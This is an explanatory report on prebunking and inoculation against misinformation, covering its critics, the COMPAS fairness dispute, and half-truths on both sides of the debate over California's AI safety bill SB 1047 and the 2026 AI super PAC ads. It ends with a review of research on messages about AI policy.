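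Most of us know that the Earth orbits the sun because experts say so. This would be a bad argument if it meant that whatever an expert says must be true, but few people argue that. The more common argument is that what an expert says is probably true, and its strength depends on facts outside the argument. *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry's later essay on the subject in Persuasion, mentions whether the expert knows this particular field, has been right before, has a motive to lie, and is trusted by others.

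Arguments from missing evidence work in a similar way. Sceptics doubt stories of satanic cults that sacrifice babies because nobody has found the bodies, and creationists doubt evolution because of gaps in the fossil record. These arguments have the same form, but Boudry and colleagues point out that a series of murders would very probably have left bodies or reports of missing babies, whereas few animals become fossils.

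Alarm can be justified too, as the philosopher Dan Williams argues in a critical Boston Review piece on *Foolproof*, van der Linden's book about inoculation. His examples show that honest messages can use four of the six techniques in the Bad News game. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional. Feminists and anti-racists have divided opinion. Senior Catholic clergy did conspire to hide child abuse. *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation, and its comparison of misinformation to a dangerous virus plays on fear. Williams does not discuss the other two techniques, impersonation and trolling, which are much rarer in honest messages.

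Lists of fallacies also give people new ways to dismiss what they dislike. According to Boudry and colleagues, climate deniers accuse scientists who cite the expert consensus of committing a fallacy, and the creationist Phillip Johnson turned the astronomer Carl Sagan's "baloney detection kit" against evolution. Boudry used to have students look for fallacies in newspapers and debates, but he dropped the exercise because the students "turned paranoid" and most of the arguments they flagged were not fallacies. This is one teacher's impression, though it fits the independent evidence that Bad News makes players more suspicious of true posts as well as false ones.

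People who teach fallacies were not convinced. Steven Novella, writing for the New England Skeptical Society (2017), accepts that the Fallacy Fork exists but disputes that it makes fallacy labels useless in practice. He reports that Pigliucci also disagrees with Boudry. Boudry recounts that Novella advised him to "get out more" and that other readers said they had plenty of real examples.

A better defence requires only that a technique be more common in misleading messages than in sound ones, whether or not it is a logical error. Lewandowsky, Ecker, van der Linden and others make this defence, citing a study by Carrasco-Farré which found that misinformation was ten times more likely than reliable information to rely on negative emotional appeals. The share of misleading messages that use a technique, divided by the share of sound ones that do, is its likelihood ratio, which is already part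 of the odds formula above. To work out how likely a message is to be misleading, the reader also needs to know how common misleading messages are where she found it.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 posts a reader sees are misleading, and that 40 per cent of the misleading posts and 4 per cent of the sound ones make a negative emotional appeal. A misleading post is then ten times as likely to make such an appeal as a sound one, but she will see the appeal in 20 misleading posts and 38 sound ones. A post that makes the appeal has a 34 per cent chance of being misleading, compared with 5 per cent for posts overall, so the appeal is a good reason to check the post. If she rejects every post that makes it, she will be wrong about two times in three.

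The ratio also depends on what researchers compare. Another study that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite found more fearful language among conspiracy theorists than among scientists. Scientists write more drily than almost everyone, including honest campaigners, so that difference does little to help someone decide which of two campaigners to believe. The ratio also varies by speaker. A frightening notice about seat-belt buckles is more credible coming from a road-safety agency than from an anonymous account with something to sell.

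A more careful definition can raise the ratio, but it also makes the technique harder to recognise. The European Commission's glossary *Persuasion techniques* defines an attack on reputation as one that focuses on people's character or past actions "instead of dealing with the actual issue". This definition rightly excludes a report that a drug company paid for a study of its own drug. But to apply it, a reader has to know what the issue is and whether the criticism is relevant to it, and a 90-second video can hardly teach that.

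The objection is therefore decisive against lessons that present these techniques as signs of falsehood, but much weaker against lessons that present them as reasons to check, especially if they include a reminder that honest people also use the techniques, as the "playbook" experiment did.

### Is misinformation the real problem?

Other critics think inoculation researchers have misunderstood why people hold false beliefs. Williams argues that in the Western countries researchers have studied most, outright falsehoods are a tiny part of what most people read. A small minority of people read a lot of them, mostly because they seek out claims that support what they already believe. On this view, people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and more suspicion would make them worse at learning from reliable sources. In *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, Williams suggests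 that false beliefs are often a sign of deeper social problems, which would need political remedies such as making institutions more trustworthy.

Sacha Altay and colleagues reach similar conclusions. PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* reports that they identified six common misconceptions, three about how much misinformation circulates and three about its effects. They also reject the comparison with a virus because, in a passage quoted by Red Sails, they write that it recalls old theories of communication in which audiences were passive and believed nearly everything they heard. Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem?*, ask whether efforts against misinformation match its real scale or only the scale people imagine.

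Lewandowsky, Ecker, van der Linden and others reply that a few falsehoods can do great harm. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through Indian WhatsApp groups and led to lynchings that killed 29 people. In the United States, nearly 75 per cent of Republicans considered the 2020 presidential election legitimate on election day, but that share fell to about 40 per cent within days, as Donald Trump claimed fraud.

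That second example supports both sides. Opinion changed far too fast for lifelong attitudes alone to explain it, but the voters had just learned that their candidate was losing, which gave them a motive to believe the claim. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that misinformation can be both a symptom and a cause. Distrust can make a rumour attractive, and the rumour can then increase the distrust.

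People disagree about the scale of misinformation partly because they define it differently. Plain falsehoods are rare, but misleading content as a whole is common and probably does more harm, as the Facebook study of vaccine headlines suggests. Somebody has to judge what counts as misleading, though, and an article in Scientific American describes the problem this creates for researchers. They will face few objections if they study only obvious falsehoods, but they will miss most of what misleads the public, and studying misleading content more broadly invites accusations of bias.

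*Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines misinformation about science as information that "asserts or implies" claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. The report accepts that the concept is hard to measure, including how inaccurate a claim must be before it counts. It also points out that researchers have studied rumours and propaganda for decades, in response to critics who say there can be no science of misleading content.

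The word "implies" extends the definition to half-truths. One of the committee's examples is a *Washington Post* headline that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was correct, but it can happen even if the vaccine works well, when most people are vaccinated. Experts do not all agree on what counts as misinformation. In a 2023 survey reported by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, more than half of 150 misinformation experts agreed or tended to agree that it includes clickbait headlines, such as the one about the doctor who died after a vaccination, but a large minority did not.

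Some critics think the main question is who gets to decide what is misleading. In *What's Wrong with Misinformation?*, Martin looked at several studies of COVID misinformation and found that the researchers assumed they had the truth. They ignored the struggle over who may apply the label and the possibility that a view labeled misinformation was a reasonable alternative.

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest detecting deliberate deception by comparing what people say in public with what they say in private or in court. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer while knowing it existed. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani called the 2020 election "an absolute fraud" in front of reporters and told a judge ten days later, "This is not a fraud case." This method doesn't require trusting a neutral expert, because the evidence is the speakers' own words. But such evidence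 often comes to light years later, and it doesn't help with people who are sincerely mistaken.

They also answer that experts need not judge alone what is misleading. In several studies, the combined ratings of ordinary people came close to those of professional fact-checkers. However, the groups have to be politically balanced, and the results are less reliable when people choose which posts to rate.

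Neither answer produces a neutral definition that would cover every message, but a prebunk only has to show that a particular claim is misleading. Its makers can publish their reasons and evidence for others to examine, and the critics are right that "experts consider this misinformation" is a poor substitute. *Misinformed about misinformation* similarly asks scholars to be open about the assumptions they use when they call content misleading and people misled.

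### Strengthening people's reasoning or steering it

Even an accurate prebunk can seem disrespectful. Williams calls the comparison with vaccination technocratic, because it puts experts in charge of protecting the masses from bad ideas. Defenders reply that a prebunk removes nothing from public debate and that people are free to ignore it. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that social media companies already choose what people see, using algorithms designed to keep them on the site. Those choices therefore influence people's views even if they never see a prebunk.

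Prebunking is milder than censorship, but that does not mean it helps people think for themselves. To do that, a prebunk should give them reasons they can examine and leave them able to change their minds if they find better ones.

Technique-based messages seem at first to be less open to misuse, because they do not tell anyone what to believe about vaccines or elections, and viewers can apply the lesson to any side. An issue-based message is written to support a conclusion chosen in advance, but readers can check its refutation. For example, a driver who reads that few crashes involve fire can look up the figure and object if it is wrong.

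A lesson about manipulation techniques is harder to dispute than one about a specific claim. Suppose a government knows that a report on unsafe hospitals will appear in a month, and it pays for a video about people who exploit fear. The video never mentions hospitals, and everything in it may be true. It could still make viewers distrust the report, and they would have no claim to check or dispute. The government would have steered them by choosing the technique and timing, even though the lesson looks neutral.

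One safeguard is for the makers of a campaign to follow their own lesson. If they warn against emotional language, they should not rely on ominous music, and if they warn against personal attacks, they should not call their opponents liars without evidence. They should also take examples from several political camps, including their own. Fictional examples, like those in the five technique videos, are less likely to offend, but they don't let viewers practise on messages from people they like.

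Careful wording is a weaker safeguard. Boman calls for research on autonomy support, or language that acknowledges people's freedom to choose, in company prebunks. A sentence such as "the decision is yours" may well reduce irritation, but it gives people no reason to believe the company and could make a misleading prebunk more effective.

The forewarning is the part of an inoculation most likely to steer people, because it tells them what to think of a speaker before they have heard the argument. A specific, documented warning can be useful, such as one that a tobacco company funds a campaign group. A vague warning about "politically motivated groups" gives readers nothing to examine, and one like this added no detectable benefit in the American election experiment.

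### When experts disagree

The climate prebunks could counter a misleading petition with a single figure, the 97 per cent of climate scientists who agree, but many technical questions have no such figure. K. Viswanath, who chaired the National Academies committee, told a reporter that an early working definition of misinformation was information that counters the scientific consensus. According to the Pulitzer Center, this raised the questions of when something is a consensus and when dissent is legitimate, since a consensus can be wrong. The committee later changed its wording. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that under the committee's full definition, what counts as misinformation can change as evidence accumulates.

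The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is not satisfied with expert consensus as a standard either. In *Stone of Madness*, he asks how a consensus could ever change if people use it to separate truth from misinformation. This worry is mostly theoretical in a field with strong evidence, but it is practical in a young field, where a prebunk may teach thousands of people to dismiss an argument that most experts accept two years later. The communicator would then have misled them and given them a reason to ignore the next prebunk.

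Experts can also disagree when both sides have their facts right. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high-risk more than twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a given risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is too.

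| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A high-risk rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, which would satisfy Northpointe. But people in Group A who never reoffend are three times as likely to get that rating as their counterparts in the other group, and ProPublica would object to that. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can meet both standards of fairness. Better data would not end this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which kind of unfairness is worse.

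A prebunk that labeled either side's claim misinformation would itself be misleading. Before a public debate on such programs, a prebunk could instead warn people that they may hear claims that the statistics prove the program fair or biased. It could then explain that each side is using a correct figure for a different idea of fairness. This would show that neither side's certainty is justified and leave the audience to choose between the two ideas.

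Where experts disagree because the evidence is thin, a prebunk can still correct false claims about what a study measured, what a proposed law contains, or how expert opinion divides. The claim that experts agree is false in such a field, whichever side makes it. The prebunk's makers could also ask people on each side whether they recognise their own argument in the text. This would take longer and make the message duller, but it would also make it harder for one side to use the message against the other.

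Such a prebunk also needs a different measure of success. In the climate experiments, researchers could count a move towards 97 per cent as an improvement. On COMPAS, a shift in opinion for or against the program would not show that the prebunk had worked. Researchers would have to test whether people could explain what each figure means and whether they rejected overconfident claims from the side they preferred.

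## How has the debate over AI safety regulation been distorted?

Misinformation made with AI is a different problem from misinformation about AI policy. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns spent that amount before the 2026 US midterm elections. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI. A fake video might be about taxes or immigration, while a misleading claim about an AI law can be made without AI, for example in a letter to a legislator. A label that identifies fake videos would not help the legislator judge that claim.

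California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's politicians debated in 2024, is a well-documented case. Successive versions of the text are public, so readers can compare claims about the bill with what it required at the time.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill to prevent disasters caused by future AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which summarized the bill for a hearing on 18 June, the bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The threshold of 10^26 calculations was roughly ten times what any existing model had used.

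Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. A new state body called the Frontier Model Division would oversee these requirements, and the attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules.

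The committee supported the bill, called its requirements "not onerous" and wanted to "set the record straight" about them. Its analysis is therefore more reliable on what the clauses require than on whether they are good policy.

Those clauses kept changing. The table shows the parts that caused most of the argument. The March column follows the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), and the August column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

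| | March | Early June | Late June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or follow safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" that there are none, or follow safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | The same, plus very large modifications of such models | The same, but modifications must cost over $10 million |

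The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Both houses approved the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter from roughly 140 AI start-ups opposing California's AI safety bill. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, the start-ups warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

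The warning refers to a clause that required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the bill. The clause was in the text when the start-ups wrote. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false. A developer could have been prosecuted for lying about a safety test, but not for testing a model honestly and failing to foresee how a criminal would use it.

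People who lied could have gone to prison, though. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quotes a state Senate committee's estimate that extending felony perjury would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in imprisonment. Brookings also reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. Even though prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, a company that must certify a difficult judgement may reasonably fear that someone will later call it a lie.

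The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an accurate and an inaccurate claim about criminal liability under the AI safety bill SB 1047 in the same interview. The introduction to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) notes that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could mean jail for perjury. Later in the interview, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, objects to "criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". The bill contained no such liability, but a reader who had just learned about the perjury clause could easily assume that this liability followed from it.

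Legislators replaced the bill's perjury clause with civil penalties in August. Publishing a model was not a crime under the amended bill or its earlier versions, but From the New World then wrote that the bill had stopped "arresting researchers for publishing open source models" (models that anyone can download and modify).

### Proof that a model is safe

Midha also said developers would have to show that nobody could "possibly" use their models for anything the bill defined as hazardous. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly claimed that a clause called the limited duty exemption would require developers to "guarantee" against misuse.

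Under the early June text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by giving "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability. Reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that could not give this assurance could still train the model if it followed the safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. Midha was therefore wrong to describe the assurance as mandatory and absolute.

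His complaint was still better founded than the one about jail. Developers had to decide, before training a model, whether it qualified for the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Assembly committee agreed that the requirement was confusing and removed the exemption in June. But the Chamber was wrong that the clause would stop companies from training such models altogether, since they could train them without the exemption.

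Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raised a harder problem. The original developer remained responsible for a model that other people had fine-tuned, until the fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. Yet OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after only 50 to 100 training examples. The committee described the developer's duty as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model and doubted that this was possible, so it is hard to blame opponents for using the word "guarantee" too.

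In August 2024, amendments to SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a long-established standard in negligence law. Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably contributed to this change, though that is a guess about motives. It expects the change would have made companies less rigorous about safety and the law more predictable. Calvin (2024), in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the change on the grounds that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, a fair point that opponents had also made.

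### Burdens on start-ups

In the same interview, Midha said the bill "would really hurt startups and burden small developers". He argued that algorithms were improving so fast that models using far less computing power would soon match the largest ones, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover many more developers.

This does not follow from the version of the bill he was discussing. That version did not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, however capable they were. The argument would have worked against the March version, which also covered models with similar performance, but legislators had since removed that part. They had also added the $100 million condition, so falling computing prices would have removed models from the bill's coverage.

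Midha's interviewer went further and said that under the bill's parameters, the Macintosh G4, a home computer from the 1990s, would have counted as a threat to national security. A computer that performs a billion calculations a second would need about three billion years to perform 10^26 calculations.

Midha also asked whether the $100 million included salaries and the cost of data. The text excluded both, because it counted only computing power at average market prices. His question about whether earlier, unsuccessful training runs counted was better.

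Another of the firm's claims deserves more credit than it received. On 2 August, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a letter defending its criticisms. Brookings quotes the firm's claim that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and says that this misconstrued the definition of a developer. But the late June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a minimum of 3 × 10^25 calculations. The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million, which would have been unnecessary if the earlier text had contained one.

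The claim was still misleading. The most advanced models of the time had used about 10^25 calculations in total, so a start-up would have had to use three times that many just to modify someone else's model. Anyone who read only "regardless of training costs" would have imagined far fewer.

### The kill switch

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off a model others have downloaded. The Assembly committee replied that the open-source community could "rest easy", since developers would need to shut down only the models they controlled.

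The committee had promised more than the bill's late June text clearly provided. That text limited the requirement to models "controlled by a developer" when it mentioned modified versions and copies, but not when it mentioned the covered model itself. The final version added the missing words. Li's reading was reasonable, and Brookings, which harshly criticizes other claims, finds it uncertain whether Li misrepresented the bill.

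### Disagreement about policy

Much of the opposition did not depend on misreading the bill. House Science Committee Democrats warned Wiener that companies would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and that small companies would then lose the models they build on. This is the strongest form of the start-up argument, because it is compatible with the fact that the bill did not regulate start-ups directly. Checking this prediction requires evidence about how companies behave, not just the wording of the bill.

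Brookings partly agrees with the prediction. A jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless, and people can remove the safeguards from an open-source model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Supporters can cite that figure as a reason for caution before release, and opponents can cite it as evidence that the bill would have made release too risky for any company.

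Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and thought the law should instead punish people who misuse AI. He compared the bill to holding a car maker responsible for an accident after the driver had modified the car. Someone can reject this view without accusing him of distortion. Brookings, however, notes that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. If so, the final bill would have added less of a burden than opponents feared, and perhaps less protection than supporters hoped for.

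After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. One would expect critics to respond this way if their objections were mainly about policy.

The dispute was bitter. Wiener told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused a16z of lying, but named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who argued in good faith. Comparing claims with the bill's text can show that they were wrong, but not whether the people making them knew it. Midha ended his interview by urging people to read the bill, which suggests he wasn't trying to deceive them about it. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a16z also ran a website, stopsb1047.com, with a ready-made letter to representatives,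 which people could send without reading the bill.

### Claims by the bill's supporters

Supporters made misleading claims too. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed one August amendment as "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division". From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* argued that this was misleading because legislators had merely renamed the Division the Board of Frontier Models, eliminating it "in name only".

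The bill did drop the Division, but it gave three of the Division's main powers to an existing state agency, which would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The Board, which grew from five members to nine, had to approve the new thresholds. The rules for auditors, which had been voluntary guidance, became binding. Someone who read only Calvin's heading could have concluded that the state would no longer regulate these things.

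Calvin explained the transfer just under the heading, so only readers who stopped at the heading would have been misled. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) repeated the word "Elimination" but mentioned that some functions had moved. From the New World's own account was less accurate than the one it criticised, because the Board was not a new name for the Division. The June text already included both and put the Board in charge. Developers would also now send their compliance statements to the attorney general.

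The Assembly committee's assurance that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime" is a better example of a half-truth on this side. California would not have issued licences, but under the text the committee was proposing, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. For a company, that might have been much the same as needing a licence. The final version required yearly audits but did not make a certificate a condition of release.

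The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made the bill look narrower than it was. It listed the conditions under which developers would have to pay damages, and the first was that a model had caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something equally grave. Under the final bill, the attorney general could also seek a penalty if a violation caused a lesser injury, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

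Overstatements of risk are harder to establish than false claims about the bill, because nobody can check a forecast against the bill's text. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and said experts had noted that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Calvin hedged the statement but left out how much experts disagreed. Even the committee that backed the bill thought it unlikely that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, could cause a critical harm.

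On this evidence, opponents described the bill less accurately than supporters did. The opponents' claim about jail misstated what the law would punish, whereas most of the supporters' errors were omitted qualifications. But the list of opponents' errors is longer partly because Brookings looked only for misrepresentations by opponents, in a commentary it published two days before the veto to influence the governor's decision.

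### The AI super PACs of 2026

Two years later, the same disagreement reached congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums and spend them independently of the candidates. The investigative news organisation Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns in the midterms and traced the money to two rival networks (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

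| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes rules that "constrain" innovation | Wants AI safety regulation |
| Main backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; a16z and its founders | Anthropic |
| Funding from them | $125 million | $40 million |
| Committee for Democratic voters | Think Big (received $20 million) | Jobs and Democracy ($15.4 million) |
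| Committee for Republican voters | American Mission ($20 million) | Defending Our Values ($7.9 million) |

The funding figures do not show how much each side spent on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that it not be used for elections. Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose money paid for which advertisement. On the other side, a watchdog complained that Think Big and American Mission had concealed who was making their advertisements by sending over 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware companies (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

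Koltai found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. The Public First network also ran advertisements for and against Donald Trump, depending on the audience. ArcaMax quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs".

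There were exceptions. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes a Public First Action advertisement in Tennessee that supported two bills, one on children's online safety and the other on a national AI framework. A group tied to Leading the Future paid social media influencers to promote American AI. In one post, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers said the country needed to invest in American AI. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* reports that she labelled the post as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor.

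An advertisement about drug companies can mislead voters about why its sponsor supports a candidate, even though it cannot mislead them about the contents of an AI bill. A name like "Jobs and Democracy" does little to reveal the sponsor's motive. Other single-interest groups have also advertised on unrelated subjects. Sledge compares the networks to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The networks probably avoided the subject of AI because polls showed that supporters of both parties distrusted it. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries because of a dispute about AI law, but many of the voters they reached learned nothing about that dispute.

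The networks became more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### The Alex Bores race

The spending on the primaries included $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future opposed him, and the Public First network supported him.

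Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data analysis company whose clients include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. NBC News quotes the narrator of a Think Big advertisement as saying, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE."

Palantir did work for ICE, and Bores had worked for Palantir, but he had left. He says he left because he opposed the ICE work. The advertisement's present tense and the phrase "Alex Bores' tech company" suggest that he still worked there, or even owned it. Voters might still have wanted to know that he had worked for an ICE contractor, and an advertisement could have said so accurately. A fair advertisement would not have had to present his reason for leaving as fact, since that is his own account.

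The sponsor's motives were also hard to reconcile with the message. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, had backed Leading the Future, yet the network attacked a former Palantir employee over the company's work. The network was interested in the race because of AI regulation.

Jobs and Democracy replied with an advertisement about "right-wing billionaires" who thought they could buy the seat. The advertisement drew attention to the money behind the attack, but Jobs and Democracy was also spending money from a group funded by a large AI company.

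Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). His loss is not evidence that the Palantir advertisement worked, because both sides spent heavily and voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

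### The claims by kind of half-truth

Some of the claims were plainly false, and at least one was a fair reading of an unclear clause. Most of the others contained some truth but gave a false impression.

| Claim | Made by | What was true | What was missing or wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Opponents of SB 1047 | False certification was perjury | Honest mistakes are not perjury | Conclusion does not follow |
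| Developers must prove that a model cannot be misused | Opponents | An exemption required "reasonable assurance" before training | The exemption was optional, and the text did not demand certainty | Exaggeration |
| The bill covers fine-tuning regardless of cost | Opponents | The June text set no minimum cost | It set an enormous minimum amount of computing | Omission |
| The bill meant arresting researchers for publishing models | Opponents | Lying to the state was a crime | Publishing a model was not | Open falsehood |
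| The kill switch would end open-source AI | Opponents | The June text did not clearly exempt downloaded models | The effect was a prediction | Fair reading of an unclear clause |
| The Frontier Model Division was eliminated | Supporters | The Division was gone | Several of its powers had moved elsewhere | Omission, if the heading is read alone |
| The Division was eliminated in name only | Opponents | The Board remained | The Board already existed, and some duties had changed hands | Exaggeration |
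| The bill creates no licensing regime | Supporters | The state issued no licences | From 2028, release required an accredited auditor's certificate | Omission |
| A candidate deserves support for reasons unrelated to AI | Both super PAC networks | The praise may have been accurate | The sponsor's interest in AI law | Omission of motive |
| "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE" | Think Big | Palantir worked for ICE, and Bores had worked for Palantir | He had left the company | Insinuation |

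## Could a prebunk help the public judge claims about AI policy?

Nobody appears to have tested a prebunk on claims about AI risk or AI regulation. The case for trying one rests on research into related questions and on how closely AI policy resembles the subjects of that research.

### The nearest research

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes using inoculation to teach people how far to trust AI systems. Learners start out impressed by the AI, then a confident wrong answer fools them, and so they learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. Komissarov says that merely telling students AI makes things up is like McGuire's supportive defence, which gave people little protection.

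The evidence so far comes from a course with 57 students, no comparison group and no formal measure of what they learned. Komissarov describes the idea as untested. The evidence also concerns mistakes made by AI systems, whereas a voter reading about an AI bill has to judge claims made by people. Komissarov acknowledges this gap and notes that both enthusiasts and alarmed researchers often sound more certain than their evidence justifies.

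*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. An inoculation that warned participants about AI made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading AI-generated article they read.

Other researchers have tested how messages about AI change opinion. The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), involved 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that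 share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists and pessimists each reacted more to the statement that opposed their view, and people who were willing to sign a petition became more likely to choose a balanced one. But polarisation increased in some groups, including people over 65 and those with negative feelings about technology. A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy views.

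A message can affect support for regulation without mentioning any law. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered Americans' support for regulating it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a Harvard talk and discussion, the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Views changed most among people who knew least about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

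Campaigners have also tested which warnings appeal to people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the ones about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while the ones about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a case for safety rules appealed to both conservatives and liberals when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children.

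All these researchers measured how people reacted or how far their opinions moved. By that standard, a campaign could succeed by making everyone more worried about AI or less worried, depending on what its sponsor wanted. The results suggest that many opinions on AI are still unsettled, and that a single message is unlikely to settle them for long.

### How AI policy compares with earlier subjects

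People have heard a lot about AI but know little about how it works. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 78 per cent of 1,330 Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. Yet when Battiston and colleagues offered three explanations of how language models work, only 24 per cent chose the right one, fewer than would be expected from guessing. People know more about AI's everyday failings. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that 74 per cent agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer.

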